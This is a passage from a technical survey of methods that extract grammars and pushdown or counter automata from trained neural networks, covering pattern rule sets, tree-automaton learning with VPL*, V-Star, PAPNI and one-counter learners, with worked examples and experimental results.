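- C′ → C′C′ | P | Q
- Q → [C″]
- C″ → C″C″ | P | Q

As printed, this grammar generates no strings, because every production leaves at least one variable to replace. The conversion's definition also includes productions for each pattern's own strings, and adding P → and Q → [] fixes the grammar.

The extra variables record which bracket encloses the current position. Dyck-2 allows the same strings at every position, so it doesn't need this information. But if round and square brackets must alternate, as in `([()])`, the grammar uses P → (Q) and Q → [P], and merging P and Q would allow `(())`.

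### What the correctness theorem guarantees

A rule set is a minimal generator of a sequence of DFAs if it generates the sequence and removing any one of its rules, patterns or symbols would make it invalid or stop it from generating the sequence. Yellin and Weiss prove that a sequence has at most one minimal generator and that their algorithm finds it if it exists. The proof uses the fact that no two patterns open to extension can share a join state, so the place where a new pattern begins determines which pattern it extends.

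The condition is demanding because every DFA in the sequence must result from applying one rule to the DFA before it, which L* doesn't guarantee. The sequence must also use every rule at least once. Dyck-*k* has *k* starting rules, one for each kind of bracket, and *k*² nesting rules, one for each ordered pair. Since each step applies one rule, the sequence must contain at least 6 DFAs for Dyck-2, 12 for Dyck-3 and 20 for Dyck-4. If `[` never appears inside `(` in the sequence, then even though the theorem still holds, the minimal generator leaves that nesting out.

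The theorem also does not establish whether the pattern continues. If a network accepts only *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*, L* could produce A₁, A₂ and A₃ and then stop, because A₃ is exactly right. The inference algorithm would still return the grammar for unlimited *n*, because it treats the observed DFAs as the beginning of an infinite sequence and cannot detect that the sequence has ended.

### Languages that pattern rule sets cannot express

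Pattern rule sets cover the Dyck languages, including versions in which each bracket is a regular expression, but they can't express some context-free languages, such as *aⁱxbⁱ*, which has the grammar S → *a*S*b* | *x*. Any rule set for this language would have to extend some pattern that accepts a string *aʲxbʲ*, and the *x* would lie on one side of the join state. If the *x* comes before the join state, every extended string still begins with *aʲx* but has more symbols after it, so the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s no longer match. The same problem arises in reverse if the *x* comes after the join state.

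Adding all the strings *aⁱbⁱ* makes the language expressible, because *x* is then one more pattern to insert between *a* and *b*. This shows how closely the method depends on growth by insertion. A VPA can recognize *aⁱxbⁱ* without the added strings by pushing on *a*, popping on *b* and leaving the stack unchanged on *x*.

Yellin and Weiss suspect that their method also cannot handle languages that require a nondeterministic pushdown automaton, such as the even-length palindromes over 0 and 1. The natural rule for these palindromes would insert 00 between the two 0s of another 00, but the join state would then have two transitions on 0.

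### Noise and overlapping changes

The DFAs that L* extracts from a network rarely form a perfect sequence. Some contain wrong patterns, which may come from the network's mistakes or from L* itself. Yellin and Weiss observed that wrong patterns seldom repeat, so they give a pattern one vote each time it appears as the part that a DFA adds to the previous one. After counting the votes, the algorithm discards patterns below a threshold and builds rules from the rest.

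Another difficulty is that L* may apply several rules in one step. The algorithm then finds every old state with outgoing new transitions and treats each as the start of a separate pattern. For each start, it collects the new states reachable from that start without using an old transition. This works if the new patterns don't overlap and don't leave a join state ambiguous.

If one new pattern is attached to another in the same step, the algorithm often can't determine which came first. Yellin and Weiss solved one case of this problem, which arises when a Dyck language also allows neutral letters. A new pair of brackets may appear with a loop on the neutral letters inside it. If a later DFA attaches something at the state with the loop, that state must be a join state. The loop can't belong to either half of the bracket pattern, because a non-circular pattern has no loop at its initial or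 exit state. The algorithm therefore infers that two rules acted at once, one inserting the brackets and the other the loop.

The first few DFAs are often completely wrong because they reflect only very short strings. The algorithm therefore finds the starting rules last, by checking which accepted patterns begin at the initial state of the final DFA. This method fails for a pattern that occurs only at the outermost level, such as a pair of tags around a whole document, because it never receives votes as an insertion.

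### The experiment on 15 languages

For each of 15 languages, Yellin and Weiss wrote a probabilistic grammar, drew 10,000 strings from it and trained a small LSTM on them. Each LSTM had two layers, a hidden size of 10 and an input size of 4. They then ran L* for up to 1,000 seconds to extract DFAs from each network. They set the vote threshold to 2 and compared each resulting grammar with the original by hand. In the table, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and the last three languages include neutral letters or strings that may appear between brackets.

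| | Training language | DFAs | Patterns found | Patterns kept | Votes | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | *aⁿbⁿ* | 18 | 1 | 1 | 16 | correct |
| L2 | (a\|b)ⁿ(c\|d)ⁿ | 16 | 1 | 1 | 14 | correct |
| L3 | (ab\|cd)ⁿ(ef\|gh)ⁿ | 14 | 6 | 4 | 2–4 | wrong |
| L4 | (ab)ⁿ(cd)ⁿ | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | correct |
| L5 | (abc)ⁿ(def)ⁿ | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | correct |
| L6 | (ab\|c)ⁿ(de\|f)ⁿ | 22 | 9 | 4 | 3–16 | wrong |
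| L7 | Dyck-2 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 11 | correct |
| L8 | Dyck-3 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 2–9 | partly correct |
| L9 | Dyck-4 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 5–8 | correct |
| L10 | Dyck-1 with brackets abcde and vwxyz | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | correct |
| L11 | Dyck-1 with brackets ab\|c and de\|f | 24 | 6 | 3 | 5–12 | wrong |
| L12 | Alternating round and square brackets | 28 | 2 | 2 | 13 | correct |
| L13 | Dyck-1 with a, b, c | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | correct |
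| L14 | Dyck-2 with a, b, c | 17 | 5 | 2 | 5–7 | correct |
| L15 | Dyck-1 with d and abc | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3–6 | wrong |

Ten grammars were correct, one was partly correct and four were wrong. The method needed few DFAs when the sequence was clean. Six were enough for L10, even though its brackets are five letters long.

Three of the failures, L3, L6 and L11, happened because L* added alternatives in different steps. In the run on L3, for example, the seventh DFA included *ef* but not *gh*. The next DFA added *gh*, but the inference algorithm couldn't combine the two steps into one rule. L2 also has alternatives but didn't have this problem, probably because they are single letters that lead to the same state. The strings *ef* and *gh* pass through different intermediate states, which L* can discover at different times. A long counterexample also hurt the run on L3 by adding almost 30 states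 at once.

The grammar for L8 lacked some productions because certain combinations of brackets appeared too rarely in the DFAs. It also had one incorrect production, from a wrong pattern that received two votes, enough to pass the threshold. Raising the threshold to three votes removed this production, but would have left L13 with no patterns, since its only correct one had two votes. An analyst who doesn't know the right grammar has no obvious way to choose between the two thresholds.

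In the run on L15, the DFAs required a *d* between every pair of brackets, although the *d* should be optional. The inferred grammar kept this requirement. Other errors in the DFAs led to patterns with unbalanced brackets.

The score of ten out of 15 probably overstates how well the method works. L13 and L14 failed at first, and the special treatment of loops that fixed them came from studying those failures. Each result also comes from a single network, so the table doesn't show how much the grammar would change if training started from different random weights.

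A program could do some of the comparisons now done by hand. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary context-free grammars are equivalent, but all 15 training languages are visibly pushdown with a suitable division of the alphabet. For L3, *a* and *c* could push, *e* and *g* could pop, and the other letters could leave the stack unchanged. A program could then test equivalence whenever the inferred grammar fits the same division.

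### The inferred rule and the actual network

Yellin and Weiss compared each extracted grammar with the one that produced the training data and didn't measure its agreement with the network. A grammar therefore counts as "correct" if it matches the original grammar, whether or not the network does. They regard this as a strength and note that the method can find a perfect grammar even when the network generalises poorly.

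The grammar and the network must disagree on some strings, because the network's memory is finite. In practice the disagreement can begin early. Yellin and Weiss cite tests by Bernardy (2018) in which recurrent networks predicted brackets in strings up to twice as long as those in training, with accuracies from about 60% to above 90%. The grammar doesn't show the length at which the network's errors start. If three LSTMs trained on *aⁿbⁿ* begin to fail at *n* = 10, 50 and 250, their early DFAs may well be the same, and the method would then return the same grammar for all three.

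Inferring a grammar is useful when the analyst wants to know what regularity the network has learned. Z → *ab* | *a*Z*b* is much easier to read than a DFA with 41 live states that covers *n* up to 20, and the analyst can use it to choose longer strings to test. A grammar is also useful when the network is only a means of classifying strings correctly. Yellin and Weiss propose using the grammar alongside the network for long or deeply nested inputs, where the network is least reliable. That makes sense only if the inferred rule is the one the user wants.

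The grammar is an unreliable guide to what the network itself will do. For example, the GRU described earlier accepted strings with one *b* too many once *n* passed 38. The method would probably infer Z → *ab* | *a*Z*b* from DFAs that stop at *n* = 20. It is easy to prove that this grammar never generates a string with more *b*'s than *a*'s, but the network accepts some. A proof about the grammar would miss this fault because the grammar's behaviour at larger *n* is extrapolated from the DFAs rather than extracted from the network.

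Voting can similarly hide the network's errors at shallow depths. The threshold discards a pattern that appears only once, whether it is an accident of L* or a real error in the network, such as accepting `[([a]])`. The published code, tech-srl's *rnn_to_prs_cfg* (2021), writes the discarded patterns to a separate file, so an auditor can build strings from them and query the network. Similar queries would have helped with L15, where Yellin and Weiss don't establish whether the network itself required the extra *d*. If it did, that part of the "wrong" grammar described the network accurately.

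Yellin and Weiss suggest training several networks and keeping the rules that many of them share. This should recover productions missing from a single run, as in L8. It would also remove errors specific to one network, so the resulting grammar would describe the common rule more accurately but each individual network less accurately.

Anyone who applies the grammar to the network should therefore test one against the other at each depth, as with a DFA, and make no claims about the network beyond the first depth where the two disagree.

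### Networks with an external stack

Researchers extracted pushdown automata from neural networks in the 1990s, but from networks that already had a stack. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) connected a recurrent network to an external stack. Ordinary pushes and pops are all-or-nothing, which prevents training by gradient descent, so this stack stores symbols with lengths between 0 and 1. An action value of 0.6 pushes a piece of length 0.6, a negative value pops a corresponding length, and the network reads a mixture of the symbols in the top unit of length.

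An automaton can be extracted from a network with a separate stack by rounding each stack action to a push, a pop or no change, and grouping the hidden states into a small number of discrete states. A program then follows every combination of state, input symbol and stack reading to draw the transition diagram. This method doesn't require inferring a recursive rule from a series of DFAs, because the network already has a stack.

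On balanced parentheses, a network trained on 50 strings of at most eight symbols classified every string of up to 20 symbols correctly but failed on longer ones, as small errors in the stack lengths accumulated. Sun and colleagues then tested the extracted automaton on random strings of 50 to 100 symbols, and it correctly classified all those that the network had misclassified. Here too, the extracted machine was better than the network, because rounding removes the accumulated errors, but it would be a poor guide to the network's behaviour on the same strings.

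An external stack also let Sun and colleagues handle a language that pattern rule sets can't express. Each string in the language is a sequence of *a*'s and *b*'s, then a *c*, then the first sequence reversed. The network had to push *a* before the *c* and pop on *a* after it, which it learned only after they gave it a richer set of connections. They report that the automata they extracted for this language, for balanced parentheses and for 1ⁿ0ⁿ were all correct on strings of any length.

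Work on stack-augmented networks has continued, for example with the nondeterministic stack in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*. But extraction methods that rely on a visible stack don't work on an ordinary LSTM or a transformer, whose memory has no labelled push and pop operations.

### Later work

Few later methods seem to build directly on pattern rule sets. The authors' code has not changed since January 2021, although the DFAs from the experiment are still public. Muškardin and Burgstaller cite the method but learn from labelled strings whose brackets are known in advance. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) extracts grammars from networks by learning tree automata instead, and da Silva and Yovine extended that approach to transformers in 2026.

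## Extracting visibly pushdown grammars by learning tree automata

Pattern rule sets recover a nesting rule by extrapolating from a series of DFAs, each of which handles one more level of nesting than the last. Another approach rewrites every nested string as a tree. A finite automaton that reads trees can handle nesting of any depth, so the learner doesn't have to extrapolate from such a series, but the analyst must know which symbols push onto the stack and which pop from it.

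### Nested strings as trees

In the encoding that da Silva and Yovine describe, a push symbol becomes a node with two children, a pop or neutral symbol becomes a node with one child, and the leaf □ stands for the empty string. If *a* is a push symbol, *b* the pop that matches it and *c* a neutral symbol, three rules define the tree φ(w) of a well-matched string *w*:

- φ(ε) = □
- φ(cw) = c(φ(w))
- φ(a w₁ b w₂) = a(φ(w₁), b(φ(w₂)))

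In the third rule, *w₁* is the string inside the pair and *w₂* is the string after the pair. In *aabb*, the outer pair encloses *ab* and nothing follows, so the tree is a(φ(ab), b(□)). Since φ(ab) is a(□, b(□)), the full tree is a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)). In *abab*, the second pair comes after the first, so the tree is a(□, b(a(□, b(□)))). Reading the labels in preorder and skipping the □ leaves gives back the original string.

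A tree automaton works upwards from the leaves. It gives each leaf a state, computes the state of every other node from its symbol and its children's states, and accepts if the root's state is accepting. Dyck-1 needs only two states. S means "a balanced string", and P means "a closing bracket followed by a balanced string":

□ → S,  b(S) → P,  a(S, P) → S

S is accepting, and the automaton rejects a tree if no transition applies. On the tree for *aabb*, the leaves get S, both *b* nodes get P, and both *a* nodes get S. The same three transitions handle brackets nested 50 deep, for which a DFA needs 52 states. The automaton needs no stack because the encoding already pairs each pop with its push.

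A tree automaton with three states can recognize the language *aⁱxbⁱ*, which no pattern rule set can express. Its transitions are □ → E, x(E) → Q, b(E) → P and a(Q, P) → Q, and Q is the accepting state.

### L* for tree automata

Weiss traces the learning of regular tree languages, which predates its use on networks, to Sakakibara (1992) and to Drewes and Högberg (2007). The algorithm's observation table has trees as rows and contexts as columns, where a context is a tree with a hole, written •, in place of one subtree. An entry is 1 if the teacher accepts the tree formed by filling the column's hole with the row's tree.

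The learner extends the table by placing each symbol on top of the access trees it has found. A push symbol has two children, so *m* access trees give *m*² extensions for each push symbol. The table is closed if every extension has the same row as some access tree.

Suppose the target is Dyck-1 and the teacher rejects every tree that doesn't encode a string. At first, □ is the only access tree and • is the only context. The teacher accepts □ but rejects b(□), so b(□) becomes the second access tree. Every extension now has the row 0 or 1, so the table is closed.

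The proposed automaton has a fault, though. It puts b(□) in the same state as trees that can't occur in any encoding, such as a(□, □). It therefore accepts a(□, a(□, □)), whose labels spell *aa*, and the teacher returns this tree as a counterexample. The learner replaces the subtree a(□, □) with b(□), the access tree of its supposed state, and the teacher's answer changes from no to yes. The two subtrees need different states, and the context a(□, •) separates them:

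| Tree | • | a(□, •) |
|---|---|---|
| □ (access) | 1 | 0 |
| b(□) (access) | 0 | 1 |
| a(□, □) (access) | 0 | 0 |
| a(□, b(□)) | 1 | 0 |
| b(b(□)) | 0 | 0 |
| a(b(□), □) | 0 | 0 |
| a(b(□), b(□)) | 0 | 0 |

All extensions that contain a(□, □) have the row 0, 0, so the table is closed. The first two access trees represent the states S and P, and the third represents a dead state, from which no context leads to acceptance. Dropping the dead state leaves the two-state automaton above.

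### Converting the automaton to a grammar

Each state of the tree automaton becomes a variable, and the transitions become rules:

- □ → Q gives Q → ε.
- c(R) → Q gives Q → *c*R.
- b(R) → P and a(L, P) → Q together give Q → *a*L*b*R.

The Dyck-1 automaton becomes S → ε | *a*S*b*S. Jia and Tan define a well-matched VPG as a grammar in which every rule has one of these three forms. The forms correspond one to one to the encoding rules, so a finite tree automaton is enough for any language that such a grammar generates.

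### VPL* and its search of the hidden state

*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Barbot and colleagues (2021), applied this approach to RNNs. When the learner queries a tree, their method, VPL*, first checks whether the tree encodes a string. If it does, the network classifies the string; otherwise, VPL* rejects the tree without running the network.

For equivalence queries, VPL* combines random strings with an A* search that extends the most promising partial strings first, guided by the network's hidden state. Barbot and colleagues report "good preliminary results" on RNNs from earlier work.

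Other algorithms learn VPAs directly, without trees. In *Comments on* (2021), a discussion page of the International Conference on Grammatical Inference, co-author Benedikt Bollig wrote that the team had not compared VPL* with these algorithms. He thought the direct algorithms might need fewer queries on some languages because the machine they learn can be smaller.

A DFA and a tree automaton can differ in size partly because they read in opposite directions. A string of neutral symbols becomes a chain, c₁(c₂(c₃(…))), which the tree automaton reads from the far end. Suppose the neutral symbols are 0 and 1, and the tenth symbol must be 1. A DFA counts to ten and needs 12 states. The tree automaton reads backwards, so any symbol could turn out to be the tenth, and it has to remember the last ten symbols it has read, which takes 1,024 states. If the tenth symbol from the end had to be 1 instead,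 the DFA would need 1,024 states and the tree automaton 12.

### Replacing the search with random trees

The A* search needs a recurrent network whose hidden state the analyst can read. A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates after each symbol, so da Silva and Yovine replaced the search with the random test described earlier, which they applied to trees. Their version needs only the target's yes-or-no answers. They also provide what they call the first public implementation of VPL*.

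The random trees are of three kinds:

- A well-matched tree encodes a string. For example, a(□, b(□)) encodes *ab*.
- A duplicate tree spells a well-matched string but isn't its encoding. For example, a(b(□), □) also spells *ab*.
- An ill-matched tree spells a string with an unmatched push or pop. For example, a(□, □) spells *a*.

Duplicates are common. Nine different trees spell *aabb*, and only one of them is its encoding.

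The gated policy of VPL* queries the target only on well-matched trees and answers no on all others. This hides any ill-matched strings that the target accepts. The hybrid policy of da Silva and Yovine also queries the target on ill-matched trees and passes the answer to the learner, but it still answers no on duplicates.

They considered querying the target on every tree, but rejected this because duplicate trees add answers the table already holds and split states that should stay together. The splitting never stops, even for Dyck-1. Let Xₖ be the tree a(a(…a(□, □)…, □), □) with *k* pushes, which spells *aᵏ*. Putting Xₖ under another *a* whose right child is a chain of *j* pops gives a tree that spells *aᵏ⁺¹bʲ*, which is balanced only if *j* = *k* + 1. The trees X₁, X₂, X₃, … therefore all have different rows, so no finite tree automaton fits the answers.

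The hybrid policy avoids this problem when the target rejects all ill-matched strings, because it then gives the same answers as the gated policy. But the problem returns if the target accepts such strings. If the target accepts every string, for example, the hybrid policy answers yes for the tree that spells *aᵏ⁺¹bʲ* except when *j* = *k* + 1, because the tree is then a duplicate. Each Xₖ therefore needs its own state again.

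This contradicts Da Silva and Yovine's claim that the hybrid learner terminates if the target's strings are exactly those spelled by the trees that some tree automaton accepts. The all-accepting target meets this condition, since a tree automaton can accept every tree, but with exact equivalence queries the learner would never finish. A run ends only when a random test finds no difference between the learner's automaton and the target. In their experiment on this target, the gated learner returned an automaton with 2 states and the hybrid learner returned one with 21. The larger number depends on when the test happened to pass, so it doesn't measure the target's complexity.

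### Results on exact targets

Da Silva and Yovine first ran both policies on the 15 languages from the VPL* study, using an exact acceptor for each language instead of a trained network. In these runs, 24,228 of the 30,655 membership queries were for ill-matched trees, and the acceptors rejected all of those trees. Since the acceptors are correct by construction, this result tests the software but provides no evidence about trained networks.

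The two policies returned grammars of the same size for every language, and the grammars agreed on all well-matched trees in a sample of 2,000 random trees. But this comparison did not test either grammar against its target, so both could be wrong in the same way.

At least three of the results look suspicious, because the grammars for languages L8, L9 and L12 have only one rule each. Every derivation in a well-matched VPG has to end with a rule that produces ε, so a grammar with one rule generates either ε alone or nothing. If these three languages are infinite, like all 15 in Yellin and Weiss's experiment, the grammars are wrong. They would have passed the final random test because none of its trees encoded a non-empty string in the language. As with the all-rejecting DFA described earlier, this wouldn't violate the sampling guarantee.

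### Results on a transformer

The neural target was a bidirectional transformer that Molinolo De Ferrari trained on Dyck-1 in 2024. In a bidirectional transformer, each position can draw on later symbols as well as earlier ones. Da Silva and Yovine obtained these results:

| Policy | States | Grammar rules | Membership queries | Ill-matched probes | Probes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 2 | 2 | 136 | 78 | 33 |
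| Hybrid | 53 | 259 | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

A probe is a query to the network about an ill-matched tree. In the gated run, a separate detector made these queries and recorded the answers, but the learner still received the answer "no" each time.

The gated policy returned the exact two-rule grammar for Dyck-1, but the hybrid run showed that the network does not check brackets correctly. The network accepted 9,535 ill-matched probes, of which 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones. An analyst who saw only the two-rule grammar might miss these errors. The hybrid run's grammar also omits the ill-matched strings, because no well-matched VPG can represent them. Most of its 259 rules are unreachable or duplicated, and it agreed with the two-rule grammar on the well-matched trees in the sample.

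The learner chose these probes based on earlier answers and counterexamples rather than sampling ill-matched strings at random, so 9,535 out of 12,001 is not an error rate. The same network accepted 79% of the probes in the hybrid run but only 42% in the gated run. Several trees can also spell the same string, so the accepted probes may represent far fewer distinct strings. Estimating the error rate would require an independent sample from a fixed distribution of ill-matched strings.

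A single accepted probe still proves that no well-matched VPG generates the network's language. But the language may be visibly pushdown in Alur and Madhusudan's broader sense, which allows unmatched symbols. Two examples are the all-accepting target and a synthetic target that accepts balanced strings with an optional closing bracket in front.

Da Silva and Yovine restricted the trees to depth 5, so the evidence for the two-rule grammar covers only strings with shallow nesting. A tree of this depth can encode brackets nested at most four deep, with at most two groups side by side, and the grammar is an extrapolation for deeper or longer strings.

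They also tried a causal transformer by the same author, in which each position uses only earlier symbols. It rejected every non-empty string in their sample, and both policies returned a one-state automaton, so the method has only one informative result on a transformer so far.

### Why there is no unique smallest VPA

The hybrid run produced many useless rules, which is a reason to minimise the result. Da Silva and Yovine point out, however, that VPAs in general have no unique minimum, a 2005 result by Alur, Kumar and colleagues. The smallest DFA for a regular language, by contrast, is unique apart from the names of its states, because the language determines which prefixes must share a state.

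The reason is that a VPA can change its state at a push in different ways and undo the change at the matching pop. Take the well-matched strings over a push symbol *a*, a pop symbol *b* and a neutral symbol *x* that contain an even number of *x*'s. One state isn't enough, because it could not distinguish *x* from *xx*. Two states and one stack symbol are enough, and they can be arranged in at least two ways:

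| Automaton | On *x* | On push *a* | On pop *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | switch state | keep state | keep state |
| Second | switch state | switch state | switch state |

Both automata start in the same state and accept if they end there with an empty stack. The second makes extra switches, but a well-matched string has as many pushes as pops, so these cancel out and both automata accept the same strings. They are equally small, but renaming states can't turn one into the other, because *a* changes the state in only one of them.

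A learner can restore uniqueness by restricting what a push can do. In a single-entry VPA, or SEVPA, every push leads to the same state, and the stack stores the state from before the push. Muškardin and Burgstaller note that Malte Isberner's earlier query-based learner uses this form for its theoretical properties. Jia and Tan use a more general form, the *k*-SEVPA, which divides the push symbols into groups with one entry state each.

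Restricting a VPA to a single entry state can make it larger. Suppose round, square and curly brackets must enclose a number of *x*'s divisible by 2, 3 and 5 respectively. An unrestricted VPA can enter a different counting cycle for each kind of bracket, using 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 states for counting. With a single entry state, the current state doesn't show which bracket is open, so the automaton has to count modulo 30.

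Deterministic tree automata have a unique minimum for a similar reason. They compute a subtree's state before they reach the symbols around it, so the state depends only on the subtree. VPL* therefore has a well-defined automaton to learn, but the resulting VPA or grammar may not be the smallest possible.

### When the push and pop symbols are unknown

All these methods require each symbol to be labelled in advance as push, pop or neutral. Jia and Tan's learner, V-Star, infers the labels from sample inputs, called seeds, and membership queries. Jia and Tan designed it for programs that parse structured input, so the teacher might be an off-the-shelf JSON parser that accepts or rejects a file.

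V-Star looks for nesting patterns in the seeds. Roughly, two parts of a string behave like brackets if they can be repeated together but not separately. In the valid JSON text `[1]`, repeating both brackets gives `[[1]]`, which is also valid, but repeating only the first gives `[[1]`, which is not. The digit can be repeated alone, as in `[11]`, so it isn't half of a bracket pair.

Labels on single characters don't work for every format. In XML, `<p>` opens an element and `</p>` closes it, but both contain `<`, `p` and `>`, so none of these characters can always push or always pop. V-Star therefore also infers tokens, which are sequences of characters, and labels those.

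The remaining steps resemble those of the other query-based methods. V-Star learns a VPA with an adaptation of L* and replaces equivalence queries with tests on strings derived from the seeds. Jia and Tan prove that for any visibly pushdown language with single-character labels and uniquely paired push and pop symbols, some finite set of seeds leads to exact learning. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an analyst's seeds are sufficient. If no seed contains curly brackets, for example, V-Star has no nesting pattern to infer them from.

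Jia and Tan report that V-Star is more accurate than the earlier tools GLADE and ARVADA on practical grammars, including S-expressions, JSON and XML. Those tools learn context-free grammars without using push and pop symbols. In its evaluation, ARVADA decided whether two substrings were interchangeable by comparing only the four characters on either side of each. A pair of brackets can enclose text of any length, which gives V-Star more information about the structure.

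Unlike a parser, a neural network may not apply rules exactly. The transformer above accepted thousands of ill-matched probes, and if a network accepts both `[[1]]` and `[[1]`, V-Star has no evidence that the brackets form a pair. An analyst who already knows the bracket pairs should therefore supply them when extracting from a network.

### When only labelled samples are available

Sometimes the analyst can't query the network and has only a record of strings and the network's answers. Muškardin and Burgstaller's PAPNI learns a VPA from such a record if the push and pop symbols are known. It discards every string that isn't well-matched and recodes the rest by attaching to each pop symbol the push symbol it matches. It then gives the recoded strings to RPNI, a standard algorithm for learning a DFA from labelled samples.

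RPNI merges the states of a prefix tree, as ALERGIA does. It allows a merge only if the automaton stays deterministic and consistent with every label. Finally, PAPNI adds a stack to the resulting DFA so that it rejects ill-matched strings.

Recoding can make a language much simpler. In Dyck-2, the string `([])` becomes `(`, `[`, `]` matched with `[`, and `)` matched with `(`. The incorrect string `([)]` contains the symbol "`)` matched with `[`", which never occurs in a correct string. The DFA needs only one live state, because it has to reject only that symbol and "`]` matched with `(`".

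The recoded alphabet is larger, since it has one symbol for every combination of a pop and a push. Two kinds of bracket give 6 symbols instead of 4, and 128 kinds give 16,512 instead of 256. The samples should ideally include all of these combinations, so PAPNI may need many more examples than RPNI.

The recoding also limits which languages PAPNI can learn. Its automata push only the input symbol, whereas a general VPA can also store information about its state on the stack. A finite number of states can't hold a separate piece of information for every open bracket, though Muškardin and Burgstaller argue that the restriction loses nothing because the states can hold the extra information.

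Suppose each opening bracket follows an *x* or a *y*, and the same letter must follow the matching closing bracket, as in `x(y()y)x`. A general VPA pushes the letter along with the bracket, then pops both at the closing bracket and checks that the next letter matches. With *n* brackets open, there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of letters to remember, but PAPNI's stack contains only *n* identical brackets. VPL* can learn this language, since a well-matched VPG generates it. PAPNI could learn it only if someone first replaced `x(` and `y(` with two different push symbols.

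Muškardin and Burgstaller compared PAPNI with plain RPNI on 13 languages, including Dyck languages, variations on *aⁿbⁿ* and simple arithmetic expressions. For each language they generated 10,000 random strings of 4 to 50 symbols, learned from half and tested on the rest. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted strings that are in the language with the share of strings in the language that are accepted. Accuracy would be misleading because strings in the language can be very rare, with only 13 among about 5,000 for the first language.

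| Language | PAPNI: states | PAPNI: F1 | RPNI: states | RPNI: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.998 | 33 | 0.916 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.85 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 53 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 67 | 0.327 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.981 | 55 | 0.159 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.819 | 42 | 0.159 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 246 | 0.596 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.0 | 85 | 0.892 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 63 | 0.929 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.480 |
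| 12 | 23 | 0.970 | 85 | 0.643 |
| 13 | 2 | 1.0 | 39 | 0.981 |

PAPNI reached a perfect score on seven languages, and manual inspection confirmed that the seven automata were correct. The paper's text gives the other scores as 0.8 or higher, but language 11 scored only 0.6. PAPNI had at most 10 positive examples to learn from for language 11, and also for language 3, which scored 0.85. It had an advantage on every language because it was given the push and pop symbols, so it could reject every ill-matched test string without learning anything.

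None of these experiments involved a neural network, although Muškardin and Burgstaller suggest RNNs as an application. If PAPNI learned from a network's answers, it would miss the same kind of error as the gated policy, because it discards strings such as `)(` before learning starts, even if the network accepted them. An analyst should therefore search the discarded strings for accepted ones, which takes no further queries and would reveal errors like those of the bidirectional transformer.

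## Learning counter automata

In a VPA, the input symbol alone determines whether the automaton pushes or pops. In a one-counter automaton, the current state can also determine whether the counter goes up or down, so these automata recognise some languages that no VPA does, such as the strings with equally many *a*'s and *b*'s. The learner therefore has to work out how the counter changes.

L*'s test for a new state separates too many prefixes for learning counter automata. A one-counter automaton for *aⁿbⁿ* is in the same state after *aa* and *aaa*, but with different counter values. Adding *bb* produces a string in the language only for *aa*, so L* gives the two prefixes different states, and the answers to its queries don't indicate that they should share one.

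The accepted strings don't determine the counter values either. One automaton for *aⁿbⁿ* adds 1 at every *a* and subtracts 1 at every *b*. Another records in its state whether the number of unmatched *a*'s is odd or even, and changes its counter only at every second letter. After *aaaa*, the first counter is at 4 and the second at 2, but both automata accept the same strings, so membership queries can't reveal which one the teacher is using.

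### The repeating part of the configuration graph

A configuration is a state together with a counter value. The graph below contains every configuration from which an automaton for *aⁿbⁿ* can still accept. The automaton is in state A while it reads *a*'s and in state B while it reads *b*'s, and it accepts in B with the counter at 0.

```
counter     0            1            2            3

A         (A,0) --a--> (A,1) --a--> (A,2) --a--> (A,3) --a--> ...
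                      /            /            /
                   b            b            b
                /            /            /
B         (B,0) <--b-- (B,1) <--b-- (B,2) <--b-- (B,3) <--b-- ...
```

The graph is infinite, but every column from 1 onwards has the same arrows. An *a* leads from A to the A one column to the right, and a *b* leads from either state to the B one column to the left. Column 0 differs because no *b* can follow there. A finite description therefore needs only column 0 and one copy of the repeating column, which together give an automaton with two live states and a counter.

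A learner has to find the repetition in a finite part of the graph. With the counter limited to 3, the language has a DFA with seven live states, four for A and three for B. Columns 1 and 2 have the same arrows, so the learner can guess that the pattern continues. Column 3 is incomplete because reaching B with the counter at 3 requires a fourth *a*. This DFA is the same as A₃ in the grammar inference example. Yellin and Weiss look for the rule by comparing successive DFAs, while a counter learner compares columns within one DFA.

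In other languages the repetition may start later and span several columns. Neider and Löding proved in 2010 that the repetition always appears eventually if the input symbols determine the counter's moves. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet, 2021) extended this result to all deterministic one-counter automata that take one step per symbol.

### Learning from counter values

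Neider and Löding's learner sets a limit on the counter and uses L* to learn a DFA up to that limit. It uses a partial equivalence query to check that the DFA accepts exactly the strings in the language whose counter never exceeds the limit. The learner then tries every possible start and length for the repeating part of the DFA, builds a one-counter automaton from each match, and tests it with an ordinary equivalence query. If none passes, the learner raises the limit and continues.

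This learner can compute the counter value from the string. Bruyère and colleagues do not assume this, and add a counter-value query, in which the teacher gives the counter's value after a string. Fahmy and Roos claimed to solve the same problem in 1995, but neither Bruyère and colleagues nor Böhm and colleagues could reconstruct the 1995 algorithm.

The learner queries counter values only for prefixes of strings already known to be in the language, so some table entries stay blank. These blanks can make plain L* loop forever. Suppose each string in the language has *n* *a*'s, then a *b*, then a remainder with at least *n* more *a*'s, and the counter limit is 1. At first the table has no string of the language that begins with *abb*, so the entry for *abb* is blank. Its row matches no access string's row, so L* makes *abb* an access string. This adds *abba* to the table, and because *abba*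 is in the language, the learner can fill in the value for *abb*. But now the entry for *abbb* is blank, and the process repeats. Bruyère and colleagues break the loop by adding suffixes for which the table records only whether a string is accepted.

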